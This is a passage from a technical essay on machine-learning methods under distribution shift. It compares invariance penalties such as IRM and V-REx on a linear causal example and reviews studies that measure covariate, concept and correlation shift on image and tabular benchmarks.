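In case A, the label rule for the full input, P(Y | X₁, X₂), is the same in both environments, so this is pure covariate shift. Ahuja and colleagues point out that ERM and IRM have the same target under this kind of shift. The pooled solution (0.5, 0.5) has a risk of 0.5 in each environment, half that of the causal predictor.

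If c later changed to −1, the risk of (0.5, 0.5) would be 3.5, while the causal predictor's would still be 1. None of the penalties could have prevented this, because X₂ behaved the same way throughout training.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, state what is missing. They study linear predictors trained on two environments and look for weights at which the two mean gradients are equal. Let G_e be the matrix of second moments of the inputs in environment e, and let Z_e be the vector of averages of each input times the label. Equal gradients then mean that

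(G₁ − G₂) w = Z₁ − Z₂.

They prove that the only solution is the causal predictor under three conditions:

1. The mean of the label given its causes is linear and the same in every environment.
2. The average of each input times the causal predictor's error is the same in every environment.
3. The matrix G₁ − G₂ has an inverse, which requires the inputs to vary between environments in every direction.

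Case A meets the first two conditions but not the third. The equation reduces to w₁ + w₂ = 1, which holds on a line of predictors, and (0.5, 0.5) has the lowest average risk on that line.

One of their simulations, on the same graph, meets all three conditions. The variance of X₁ is 2 in one environment and 1 in the other, and the variance of the noise in X₂ is 4 and 2. Equal risks now require

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 2w₂² = 0,

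so V-REx selects exactly (1, 0). Equal mean gradients and IRMv1 also lead to (1, 0), and in the simulation the estimated weights moved towards it as the penalty grew. The three approaches thus agree when the environments add different amounts of variation to the inputs and leave the rest of the process alone.

### Case B: protection against the wrong change

A change in label noise breaks the second condition, because the average of N X₂ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Equal gradients then require w₂ = 1 but leave w₁ free, and minimizing the average risk gives w₁ = 0. V-REx gives the same answer, as it did in the earlier regression where only the noise in Y varied. IRMv1 requires w₂ to be 0 or 1, but no real w₁ satisfies its constraint when w₂ = 1, so it returns the causal predictor.

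The V-REx solution (0, 1) makes some sense, because its error is only the noise in X₂, so its risk stays at 1 however noisy the label becomes. If s rose to 10, the causal predictor would have a risk of 10 and the V-REx solution a risk of 1. If the noise in X₂ rose to 10 instead and s stayed at 1, the two risks would swap. V-REx and gradient matching select a predictor whose risk is unaffected by the change that occurred in training, and its success depends on new environments differing in the same way.

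Berarducci and colleagues make this precise for a related penalty of their own, with weight γ. They prove that their objective equals the worst risk over a set of environments whose second moments stay within a bound that γ controls. In case B the objective comes to

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (2.5 + 1.5γ)(1 − w₂)² + w₂²,

which is simply the risk in an environment with a noise variance of 2.5 + 1.5γ. Increasing γ prepares the model for noisier labels, and for nothing else.

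They distinguish this robustness from causality. In another simulation, they shift the label directly and include a hidden confounder, and their estimator tends to weights of 0.44 and −0.92, although the causal weights are 1 and 0. X₂ is a negative effect of the label there, and they consider it useful for robust prediction because it carries information about the shift in Y. I would add that a user has to know that the shift will again be in Y, which the two training environments can suggest but not establish.

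An experiment supports the calculation. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, built a regression task with five causes and five effects of the label, in which the spread of the causes and the label noise rise together. This combines cases A and B. They trained on three environments and tested on data in which they had shuffled the effects, so any reliance on effects would raise the error. Averaged over the environments, the squared errors were:

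| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Trained with shuffled effects | 10.4 |
| AND-mask | 10.6 |
| IRMv1 | 11.2 |
| ERM | 13.4 |
| IGA | 17.5 |

IGA, which matches mean gradients, did worse than no penalty. Koyama and Yamaguchi, who proposed IGA, left this task out of their experiments because it falls outside their theory.

The AND-mask's good result is more surprising. At the causal predictor, the gradients for the X₂ weight have the same sign in both environments in all three cases, so the mask would let training add X₂ until increasing its weight no longer helps in one of the environments. The best weight on X₂ in a single environment of the worked example is s/(s + 1), which is close to zero when there is little noise. One of the three environments in the experiment had very little noise, which probably explains why the mask kept the effects out. With s at 1 and 4, the mask would not keep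 X₂ out.

### Case C: two environments are not enough

In case C the relation between the label and its effect changes, which is the situation for which invariance methods were designed. V-REx nevertheless selects (0.5, 0.5). The difference between the two risks is

w₂(4 − 2w₁ − 6w₂),

which is zero if w₂ = 0 and also if w₁ = 2 − 3w₂. The lowest risk under the first condition is 1, at the causal predictor. Under the second it is 0.5, at (0.5, 0.5), so the average risk favours the wrong answer. In a new environment with c = −1, this predictor has a risk of 3.5, compared with 3.1 for ERM and 1 for the causal predictor.

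A third environment with any other value of c would rule it out. At c = 3, for example, its risk is 1.5. For the same reason, the theorem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* requires three interventions on each input.

IRMv1 has a milder version of the problem. The predictor (−0.5, 0.5) also has a derivative of zero in both environments. Its risks are 1.5 and 0.5, so its average risk is 1, the same as the causal predictor's. If the variables are normal, it also satisfies exact IRM, because the mean label equals the prediction at every value in both environments. Adding an environment with a third value of c excludes it. Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theory requires more than two environments even with only two inputs, and in this example two are too few.

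A large but finite λ breaks the tie in favour of a predictor near (1, 0). The IRMv1 penalty is so flat there that a small spurious weight barely increases it. The weight on X₂ therefore shrinks only as the inverse cube root of λ, and is still about 0.03 at λ = 1,000.

Equal mean gradients require (2, 0), as in Koyama and Yamaguchi's own linear example, where their extra gradient step restores (1, 0).

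### Case D: no stable rule to find

Now suppose that b is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, and leave X₂ out. The predictor wX₁ has risk (b − w)² + 1. ERM minimizes the average of the two risks, which gives w = 1.5. The risks are equal only at this w, so V-REx returns the same predictor for any λ. The mean gradients are 2(w − 1) and 2(w − 2), which differ by 2 for every w, so a penalty on their difference has no effect. Fishr's penalty is zero at w = 1.5, so Fishr also returns this predictor.

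The IRMv1 derivative is 2w(w − b). It is zero at w = 0 or 1 in the first environment and at w = 0 or 2 in the second, so only w = 0 satisfies the constraint in both. If training starts at w = 0, the AND-mask increases the weight to 1 and stops, because the two gradients then no longer share a sign. The table gives the resulting risks, including those in two possible new environments.

| Method | Weight on X₁ | b = 1 | b = 2 | New, b = 3 | New, b = −1 |
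|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, V-REx, Fishr | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 7.25 |
| AND-mask | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| IRMv1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Equal training risks do not protect the V-REx predictor in an environment with b = 3. Its risk is 1.25 on every mixture of the two training distributions, even with negative weights, but this environment is not such a mixture. (A mixture with the right average of X₁Y would give Y a variance of 8, and the true variance is 10.) IRMv1 does not use X₁, which helps if the slope may change sign and hurts if it may not. We cannot tell from the training data which is more likely.

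Arjovsky and colleagues exclude this case, but they expect IRM to tolerate small violations of their assumptions. In the worked example, it does so only for moderate penalties. With slopes of 1 and 2, the weight in the IRMv1 solution drops abruptly from 1.31 to 0.19 as λ passes 1, and with slopes of 1 and 1.1, the drop comes at a λ of about 100. A λ that works well when the slope is exactly stable could therefore make IRMv1 discard a good feature whose slope varies by 10%.

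Adding the effect, X₂, back as an input helps. If c stays at 1, ERM on both inputs selects (0.67, 0.56), with a risk of 0.56 in each training environment, 0.95 at b = 3 and 1.74 at b = −1. X₂ is the more stable input here because the arrow from the label to X₂ is unchanged, while the arrow into the label has changed.

Goddard and Xiang (2026) make fuller use of this kind of stability in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. They consider full invariance of the label's conditional distribution too restrictive when the label mechanism can change. They split that distribution into a part that is the same in every environment, which they learn from the training environments, and a part that they estimate from unlabelled inputs in the new environment. Their method is for class labels, but the linear model illustrates the idea. Since X₂ equals Y plus noise, the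 mean of X₂ given X₁ is bX₁, so regressing X₂ on X₁ in the new environment gives b without labels. At b = 3, the corrected predictor 3X₁ has a risk of 1 instead of 3.25, and the best combination of both inputs has a risk of 0.5.

Domain generalization provides no such inputs, so the comparison with the penalties is not quite fair. The method also assumes that the effect is stable. If c had changed to 2 as well, the regression would suggest a slope of 6.

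### What a variance bottleneck would do

In this model, a bottleneck that adds γ times the variance of the prediction divides the pooled ERM weights by 1 + γ. At γ = 1 the solution is (0.25, 0.25) in case A, (0.14, 0.36) in case B and (0.2, 0.2) in case C. The ratio of the two weights does not depend on γ, so the bottleneck does not favour the cause over the effect. At the causal predictor, it pushes the X₁ weight towards zero in every case.

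This does not contradict the theory behind bottlenecks, because X₂ is not surplus here. It contains information about N that X₁ lacks, so removing it raises the training error. Adding the exact IRMv1 constraint repairs case B by leaving only the predictors (1, 0) and (0, 0). The combination selects the causal predictor if γ is below 1 and the zero predictor if γ is above 1.

### Limits of the linear example

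V-REx has a zero penalty in case A because the model keeps the label noise the same at every value of X₁. The penalty would not be zero if some inputs were harder to predict than others, as in the earlier example with easy and hard inputs. IRMv1's advantage in case B depends on squared error with additive noise, and does not extend to changes in the rate of labelling errors. The model also assumes unlimited data and a correct linear form, which excludes the situations in which covariate shift hurts ERM and a penalty might help.

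The ranking of methods can reverse in classification. Aubin and colleagues include a linear task modelled on cows and camels, in which the animal determines the label but its features are 100 times smaller than those of the background. When Koyama and Yamaguchi ran it with five training environments, IGA and ERM made almost no errors, while IRM had an error rate of 46%. In the regression task, IGA had been the worst method and IRM one of the best. When a feature is small but perfectly informative, classification accuracy depends on how fast the model learns to use that feature, which none of the formulas above describe.

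Linear results may also fail to carry over when the model must learn which data to combine. In *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from almost the same model, with X₂ equal to Y plus noise and a term that depends on the environment. They prove that V-REx and IRMv1 can learn to use only X₁. They then let each label depend on the features of neighbouring points in a network, such as papers linked by citations, so the model must also learn how many links away to use features from. If it uses the wrong distance, no fixed weight on the correct feature satisfies the IRMv1 condition in every environment. Even when the model can adjust the distance, both objectives have several solutions, some of which use the spurious feature.

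## Which shifts real datasets contain

So far, the evidence on which penalty suits which shift has come mostly from constructed examples. Real datasets are harder to classify because P(Y|X) depends on the choice of features, and we can't compare it between environments on inputs that appear in only one of them. Studies of image data and tabular data handle these problems differently and reach different conclusions.

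### Measuring diversity and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues assume that the same labelling rule holds in every environment. Hidden features Z₁, such as an airplane's shape, determine the label, while other features Z₂, such as its colour, do not. Every value of Z₁ occurs in both environments with the same label probabilities. Each value of Z₂ is either missing from one environment or has different label probabilities in the two.

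Let p and q be the probability densities in the training and test environments. Let S be the set of values of Z₂ for which p(z) or q(z) is zero, and let T be the set for which both are positive. The two measures are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz
D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift is the share of data with features that the other environment lacks, averaged over the two environments. Correlation shift is the change in label probabilities on shared features, weighted by the square root of the product of each feature's probabilities in the two environments, so features that are rare in either environment count little. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, and both colours are equally common, the correlation shift for colour is 0.8.

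Ye and colleagues estimate the two measures as follows.

1. They train a network to tell which environment an example comes from, given its label and eight features that the network extracts from the image. To do this well, the network must find features whose joint distribution with the label differs between environments.
2. They fit a smooth density to these features in each environment, for all the data and for each class.
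3. They draw 10,000 feature values. A value counts towards diversity shift if either density is almost zero there, and towards correlation shift if both are clearly positive.
4. They average the two formulas over the draws.

The procedure was checked on versions of Colored MNIST in which the link between colour and label varied. The table compares the procedure's estimates with the values the formula gives under the usual 25% label noise. In the first environment, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time.

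| Agreement in the second environment | Formula, colour only | Formula, shape and colour | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The estimates match the third column closely. Correlation shift is defined on the spurious feature alone, but the network's features apparently include shape as well. A very small network gave about 0.79, so it probably kept only colour. Like concept shift, the measured value therefore depends on which features the network extracts.

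### How they differ from covariate and concept shift

Diversity shift and correlation shift resemble covariate shift and concept shift, respectively, but are not equivalent to them. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) call diversity shift a generalization of covariate shift and attribute correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both a feature and the label.

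The formulas support only part of this. Covariate shift includes any change in how common an input is, whereas diversity shift counts only features that one environment lacks altogether. Suppose snow appears in 1% of the photographs in one environment and 50% in another, and is independent of the label in both. P(X) differs greatly between the two environments, but both of Ye and colleagues' measures are zero.

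Correlation shift need not involve concept shift either. If an image shows everything that determines its label, P(Y|X) for the whole image cannot change. The version of Colored MNIST with noiseless labels and selected images is an example. Between environments where colour agrees with the label 90% and 10% of the time, its correlation shift is 0.8 when measured on colour alone and zero when measured on shape and colour together.

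Ye and colleagues also assume that P(Y) is the same in both environments, and suggest reweighting the examples when it differs. Reweighting can remove a shift or change its type. At the two clinics where only the flu rate differs, it removes the shift completely, although the original P(Y|X) for coughing patients is 31% at one and 80% at the other. Clinics A and B share one label rule, so their original data contain only covariate shift. But after reweighting each to half flu patients, a patient with contact has flu with probability 67% at A and 56% at B, and the correlation shift is 0.09.

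### Where image datasets fall

These are Ye and colleagues' estimates, with standard errors over five runs:

| Dataset | What differs | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Visual style | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | Visual style | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
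| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA, modified | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | Link between background and object | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions of the objects | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new sample of similar photographs | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most of the datasets have mainly one kind of shift. The first four have almost no measured correlation shift, and the next three have mostly correlation shift.

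The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of a stable label rule when diversity shift is high. The two measures add up to at most 1, because correlation shift counts only features that both environments share. Terra Incognita, with a diversity shift of 0.92, could not have had a correlation shift above 0.08, however much its label rule changed. The zero for OfficeHome is better evidence, because its environments share most of their features.

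The sizes are also uncertain. The Camelyon17 estimate is above the theoretical maximum and has a very large error. On PACS, estimates of diversity shift with other networks ranged from about 0.5 to 2.7, though the correlation shift stayed below 0.02. ImageNet-R's estimated diversity shift is only 0.06, although one would expect it to resemble PACS because it consists of paintings, cartoons and similar images.

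The three datasets with mostly correlation shift are artificial, at least in part. Colored MNIST has artificial colours. For NICO and CelebA, Ye and colleagues chose the images so that a spurious link would hold in training and then disappear or reverse. Their counts make it possible to calculate the correlation shift for the spurious feature alone:

| Dataset | Between the two training environments | Between pooled training and test data | Estimate |
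|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| CelebA, gender | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| NICO, background | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

NICO has the largest shift of the three by construction, but the smallest estimate. The extracted features probably show whether the image contains an animal or a vehicle, in which case the background adds little information about the label and P(Y|X) for the whole image should be nearly stable. NICO and CelebA are therefore closer to the noiseless, selected Colored MNIST than to the original, where colour helps predict the label even when the shape is known.

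ImageNet-V2 is the most surprising entry because its estimated correlation shift is almost as large as Colored MNIST's, even though Ye and colleagues call its visible difference from ImageNet virtually imperceptible. If the estimate is right, ordinary photographs can contain strong correlation shift that nobody designed. But ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, which is few for estimating an eight-dimensional density for each class. The estimate also doesn't identify the feature responsible, so I would not treat it as evidence for a particular spurious correlation.

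### Splitting a loss in accuracy

Studies of tabular data usually ask how much each shift hurts a trained model. Their main tool comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let R₁(x) and R₂(x) be the model's expected loss at input x in the training environment and the new one. These can be compared only at inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution that is concentrated on inputs common in each:

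s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. the average of R₁ over shared inputs minus its average over training inputs,
2. the average of R₂ − R₁ over shared inputs,
3. the average of R₂ over new inputs minus its average over shared inputs.

The middle term measures the effect of a change in P(Y|X). The first and third terms measure the effect of a change in P(X).

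Suppose we apply clinic A's rule at a clinic where 80% of patients have had contact, compared with 50% at clinic A, and 60% of those patients have flu, compared with 40%. The squared error rises from 0.165 to 0.242. About 0.050 of this increase comes from the larger share of patients with contact, whose flu status is harder to predict, and 0.027, or 35%, comes from the change in the label rule.

This percentage describes one model's loss in performance, not the size of the shift. At clinic C, A's rule predicts twice the true risk for patients with contact, but its squared error falls from 0.165 to 0.145 because their outcomes are less uncertain. The middle term is −0.02, so a study that looked only at losses in performance would miss this concept shift.

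### Shifts in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to five tabular datasets, using a tuned boosted-tree model for each pair of environments. They studied seven settings in detail:

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | Points due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 |
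| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by sampling people in California by age, because they found so few natural examples in which a change in P(X) caused most of the drop in performance. Among the 169 pairs of environments where performance dropped by more than eight points, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of pairs and over three fifths in 70%. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, attributing the drop mainly to P(Y|X) in 80% of pairs.) Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023)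 extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs in a later version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, and again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common.

If covariate shift alone rarely lowers a well-tuned model's performance by eight points, the eight-point threshold removes most of the pairs in which covariate shift dominates. The 87% is therefore better evidence of what causes large failures than of how often each kind of shift occurs.

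Liu and colleagues also found that concept shift is much less harmful on some popular benchmarks. In each of five datasets, they trained models on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest. The error was not much higher than that of the best model for the smallest group, which suggests that the label rule was mostly the same in both groups.

They argue that images differ from tables in this respect because people usually label an image by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of what determines the label. Noisy labelling would be an exception. A table contains only what someone recorded. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ, and no column records this.

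This is plausible, and it fits the evidence from Reddy and colleagues that hidden confounders can shift every part of the distribution at once. But the important distinction is how the label arises, and an image does not always contain the information that determines its label. When an X-ray is labeled with a biopsy result, much of that information may be missing from the image, just as it is from a table.

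In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 shifts between US states, 2,550 for each of three census tasks. They give the same explanation and warn that the training data may contain little information about the label rule in the new state. They wrote each row of a table as text, used a language model to turn it into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on these numbers.

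On the health coverage task, retraining the network with 32 labelled examples from the new state improved performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points on the 500 worst pairs. Zeng and colleagues report larger gains where changes in P(Y|X) did more damage, which is expected if the new labels supplied information that the training data lacked. Adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy raised the F1 score on that task by 1.4 points across all pairs, which modestly supports the idea that the missing variables are partly economic. The 7,650 pairs all come from the same 51 places and three tasks, so they are much less varied than 7,650 independent pairs would be.

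### Evidence that points the other way

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) examined 15 tasks on health, finance, education and politics in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They chose tasks on which a tuned model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, with losses from 1.3 to 34.5 points. The loss correlated with the change in P(Y), at about 0.7, but had no clear relation to their measures of covariate or concept shift.

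This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, because P(Y) can change only if P(X) or P(Y|X) does. Part of the correlation may also arise because accuracy itself depends on P(Y). A model that always predicts "no flu" is right 90% of the time where 10% of patients have flu and 50% of the time where half do. The four tasks with the largest changes in P(Y) also have the four largest losses, so they probably account for much of the correlation.

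In a further, exploratory analysis, Gardner and colleagues found that changes in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in P(X), compared with about −0.2 for the other relationships they tested. They suggest that covariate shift may be the main cause of the losses that in-domain accuracy and changes in P(Y) do not explain.

I find this weak evidence. A fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so the distribution of predictions can change only if P(X) does. We would expect a strong correlation whether or not P(Y|X) had also changed, and the correlation doesn't show which change made the predictions wrong.

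The two studies also seem to disagree about whether accuracy in training environments predicts accuracy in new ones. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across all their models and tasks. Liu and colleagues compared many models on one pair of environments at a time. They found that training accuracy explained 84% of the variation in new accuracy for the artificial age shift and 75% for the change of year, but only 4% to 51% for the five changes of place. Both results can be true, because pooling easy and hard tasks produces a correlation even if training accuracy does little to predict which model will do best on a given task.

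### An estimate for enzymes

Chen and Xia applied their transport-based measures to data from a competition on predicting the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. The data contained about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families, with 20 input features. They trained a network on the 60 families with the lowest error in preliminary training and treated each of the other 120 as a new environment. The estimated error bound lay just above the test error for most families, and its concept-shift term was large. They conclude that changes in P(Y|X) between families caused the widespread failures in the competition.

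The data do not establish that the rule linking inputs to labels differs between enzyme families, because Chen and Xia's measure also counts label differences that arise under a single shared rule when the paired inputs differ. Enzyme families may contain quite different inputs, and with about 50 mutations per family on average, the nearest pairs may not be very close. Selecting families with low error for training probably also widened the gap.

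The estimates for Colored MNIST and PACS depend on the network's features (128 for Colored MNIST and 2,048 for PACS). These features change during training, so the estimates do not give a single value of concept shift for either dataset. CORAL and MMD, which match features across environments, had smaller bounds and lower test errors than ERM on Colored MNIST.

### Testing for each kind of shift

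With labelled data from two environments, one can test each part of the distribution separately. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure each change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same. The total divides in two ways:

KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y).

They estimate the terms by training classifiers to predict the environment from the inputs, the labels or both. A classifier's probabilities show how much more common an example is in one environment than in the other. The two conditional terms follow by subtraction.

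The terms from both divisions can together identify the type of shift. Suppose 10% of patients have flu at the first clinic and half do at the second, with the same rate of coughing among flu patients at both. The total shift is 0.74 bits. Dividing it one way gives 0.19 bits for P(X) and 0.55 for P(Y|X), while dividing it the other way gives 0.74 bits for P(Y) and zero for P(X|Y). The zero identifies this as label shift. Someone who measured only P(X) and P(Y|X) would have called it mostly concept shift.

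To decide whether an estimate could be due to chance, Maia Polo and colleagues shuffle the environment labels many times and recompute the statistic. For P(X|Y), they shuffle only among examples with the same label. The equivalent test for P(Y|X) would shuffle among examples with the same inputs, but few examples have exactly the same inputs. Instead, they fit a model of Y given X, use it to generate artificial labels for the second environment, and check whether the real labels give a larger statistic than the artificial ones.

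The reliability of the test for P(Y|X) therefore depends on how accurate the fitted model is. The test guarantees a false alarm rate of at most the chosen rate plus the distance between the fitted and true joint distributions of all the test labels, and this distance grows with the number of examples. If the true probability of a label is 40% everywhere and the model estimates 41%, the distance is about 0.08 for 100 examples and 0.69 for 10,000. With a chosen rate of 5%, the guarantee for the larger sample allows false alarms up to 74% of the time, though the actual rate may be far lower.

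In high dimensions, two samples from the same distribution can also look far apart because no two points are close. Chen and Xia note that the standard transport estimate then exceeds the true distance by an amount that shrinks only like N^(−1/d) for N examples and d features. With 20 features, halving this excess takes about a million times as much data. Their correction splits each environment's sample in half and subtracts the apparent distance between the halves. This helps the covariate-shift estimate, but the concept-shift estimate still relies on the uncorrected pairing of inputs, whose theoretical guarantee depends on the same slowly shrinking distances.

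Missing overlap limits these methods too. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues requires every input in the new environment to be possible in the old one. The decomposition of Cai and colleagues attributes poor performance on unfamiliar inputs to a change in P(X), although the label rule for those inputs may differ too. With images, an irrelevant detail can remove the overlap. If each hospital's scanner leaves its own faint mark, a classifier can identify the hospital from any scan, so no image could have come from more than one hospital. Testing on features that exclude the mark restores the overlap, but the result then depends on choosing the right features.

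### Whether training environments reveal the shift to come

Without data from the new environment, a developer can apply these tests only to the training environments. The results are useful only if future shifts resemble the ones already seen, and they often do not. When predicting public health coverage, for example, a developer with data from 2010 and 2017 would attribute 13% of the loss in accuracy to changes in P(Y|X). If the developer then moved a model for the same task from Nebraska to Louisiana, it would lose more than twice as much accuracy, with 62% of the loss due to changes in P(Y|X).

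Training environments can also contain the same kind of shift as the test environment, but a much smaller one. In NICO, 40 of the 1,640 images in one training environment and 80 of the 1,640 in the other have an unusual combination of object and background. In the test environment, the share is 90%, which the training shares give no reason to expect. A test that examined the background directly could detect the small difference between the training environments, but a test on raw pixels might not.

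If a feature's relation to the label happens to be constant across the training environments, the training data cannot show that the relation might change elsewhere. This is why every method kept the effect X₂ in case A of the linear model. Similarly, a hospital group that has always used one laboratory cannot learn from its own records what a change of laboratory would do. Someone has to know how the data arise and which parts of the process might change.

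### Measurements that would settle the question

For a given dataset, the most useful evidence would be a labelled sample from environments like those where the model will be used. If the model is expected to move to new hospitals, the sample should come from hospitals outside the training set; later years from the same hospitals are a poor substitute. Several such environments are better than one, because a single environment cannot show how much the type of shift varies.

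The first step is to measure how much the old and new inputs overlap by training a classifier to tell them apart. Where it succeeds almost perfectly, only new labels give direct evidence about the new label rule. Comparing labels from both environments can reveal a change in the rule where the inputs overlap. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points in one group of similar examples, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 400 labels from each environment. A change that affects only some inputs requires a sample of that size for each group of interest, so it helps to know beforehand which groups to test.

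Liu and colleagues show one way to choose the groups. They fitted separate models in California and Puerto Rico, reweighted the data to the inputs the two places share, and used a small decision tree to find where the models' predictions differed most. The largest differences were among college-educated people in business and educational jobs, so a survey could concentrate on them.

If the label rule does differ, adding a suspected missing variable can help explain why. For example, if income depends on the same variables in both places once the data include the local cost of living, the missing variable was at least part of the cause. If the difference remains, either another variable is missing or the label mechanism itself has changed. Images with human labels allow a more direct check, in which the same annotators label images from both environments without knowing their source. If their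 labels agree with the originals, a change in annotation practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

A penalty's assumption concerns the features that the model has learned, which none of these measurements examines. Cai and colleagues' decomposition can test it, because it also works with a model's internal features in place of X. For a model trained with IRM, for example, the middle term would show whether changes in the relation between its features and the label raised its loss in a new environment. Gains on some examples can hide losses on others and keep this term small, so one would also need to compare the label probabilities at each feature value between environments. For V-REx, one would also need to check that the best predictor on the stable features has similar errors in each environment, which can't be done directly from the data until someone has identified those features.

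## Whether penalties win on the shifts they assume

A penalty can fail to raise accuracy even on a dataset that satisfies its assumption. ERM may already do well on that dataset, or training may not find the predictor it should find in theory. Only a comparison of trained models can show whether matching the penalty to the shift improves accuracy.

### Sixteen algorithms on seven datasets

In the broadest such comparison, Ye and colleagues trained ERM and 15 other algorithms on seven of the datasets whose shifts they had measured. Four have mostly diversity shift (features that only one environment contains) and three have mostly correlation shift (shared features whose relation to the label changes). They used a two-layer network for Colored MNIST and ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, for the rest. For each algorithm and dataset, they ran three searches, each time keeping the best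 of 20 random combinations of settings, and averaged the three winners' results.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with Ye and colleagues' ranking scores for each group of datasets.

| Algorithm | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score, correlation shift | Average, four diversity-shift datasets | Score, diversity shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 | 70.5 | 0 |
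| V-REx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 | 70.0 | −1 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 | 70.3 | −1 |
| IGA | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 | 70.2 | 0 |
| AND-mask | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 | 69.2 | −2 |
| Group DRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 | 68.9 | −1 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 | 69.7 | +2 |

On Colored MNIST, V-REx beats ERM by 26 points and IRM beats it by 30. But a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so V-REx is only six points better than guessing, and MMD may have learned nothing useful.

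IGA and the AND-mask did no better than ERM. The AND-mask can do little here because both training environments push the weight on colour in the same direction. IGA needs large batches, but Ye and colleagues drew batch sizes between 8 and 512, so its failure probably comes more from noisy gradients than from a wrong assumption about the shift.

The advantage of V-REx and IRM disappears on photographs. The best algorithm for each dataset beats ERM by 0.3 points on CelebA and by 2.2 points on NICO, where ERM's standard error is 1.6 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

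There are at least two other reasons to expect a near tie. Photographs like NICO's show nearly everything that determines the label, so ERM can in principle learn the right rule. ERM also seems to have learned much of that rule, since it scores 72% on NICO's test images, while a model that used only the background would score 10%.

NICO's training environments also barely differ. A model that used only the background would have error rates of 2.4% and 4.9% in them, so V-REx has to detect a difference of 2.5 points. With 32 images from each environment in a batch, sampling noise gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, nearly twice the difference itself. On Colored MNIST, the error rates of a model that used only color differ by 10 points.

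### What the ranking score measures

For each dataset, an algorithm scores +1 if its mean accuracy is above ERM's standard error bar, −1 if it is below, and 0 if it is inside. The score ignores the size of each difference, so V-REx's totals of +1 under correlation shift and −1 under diversity shift are limited evidence that matching the penalty to the shift matters. MMD gets +2 on the diversity-shift datasets even though its average accuracy is below ERM's, because a loss of 4.3 points on Terra Incognita counts no more than a gain of 0.2 on PACS. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to 0.0, so almost any difference there counts. Under correlation shift, group DRO ranks above IRM although its average accuracy is nine points lower.

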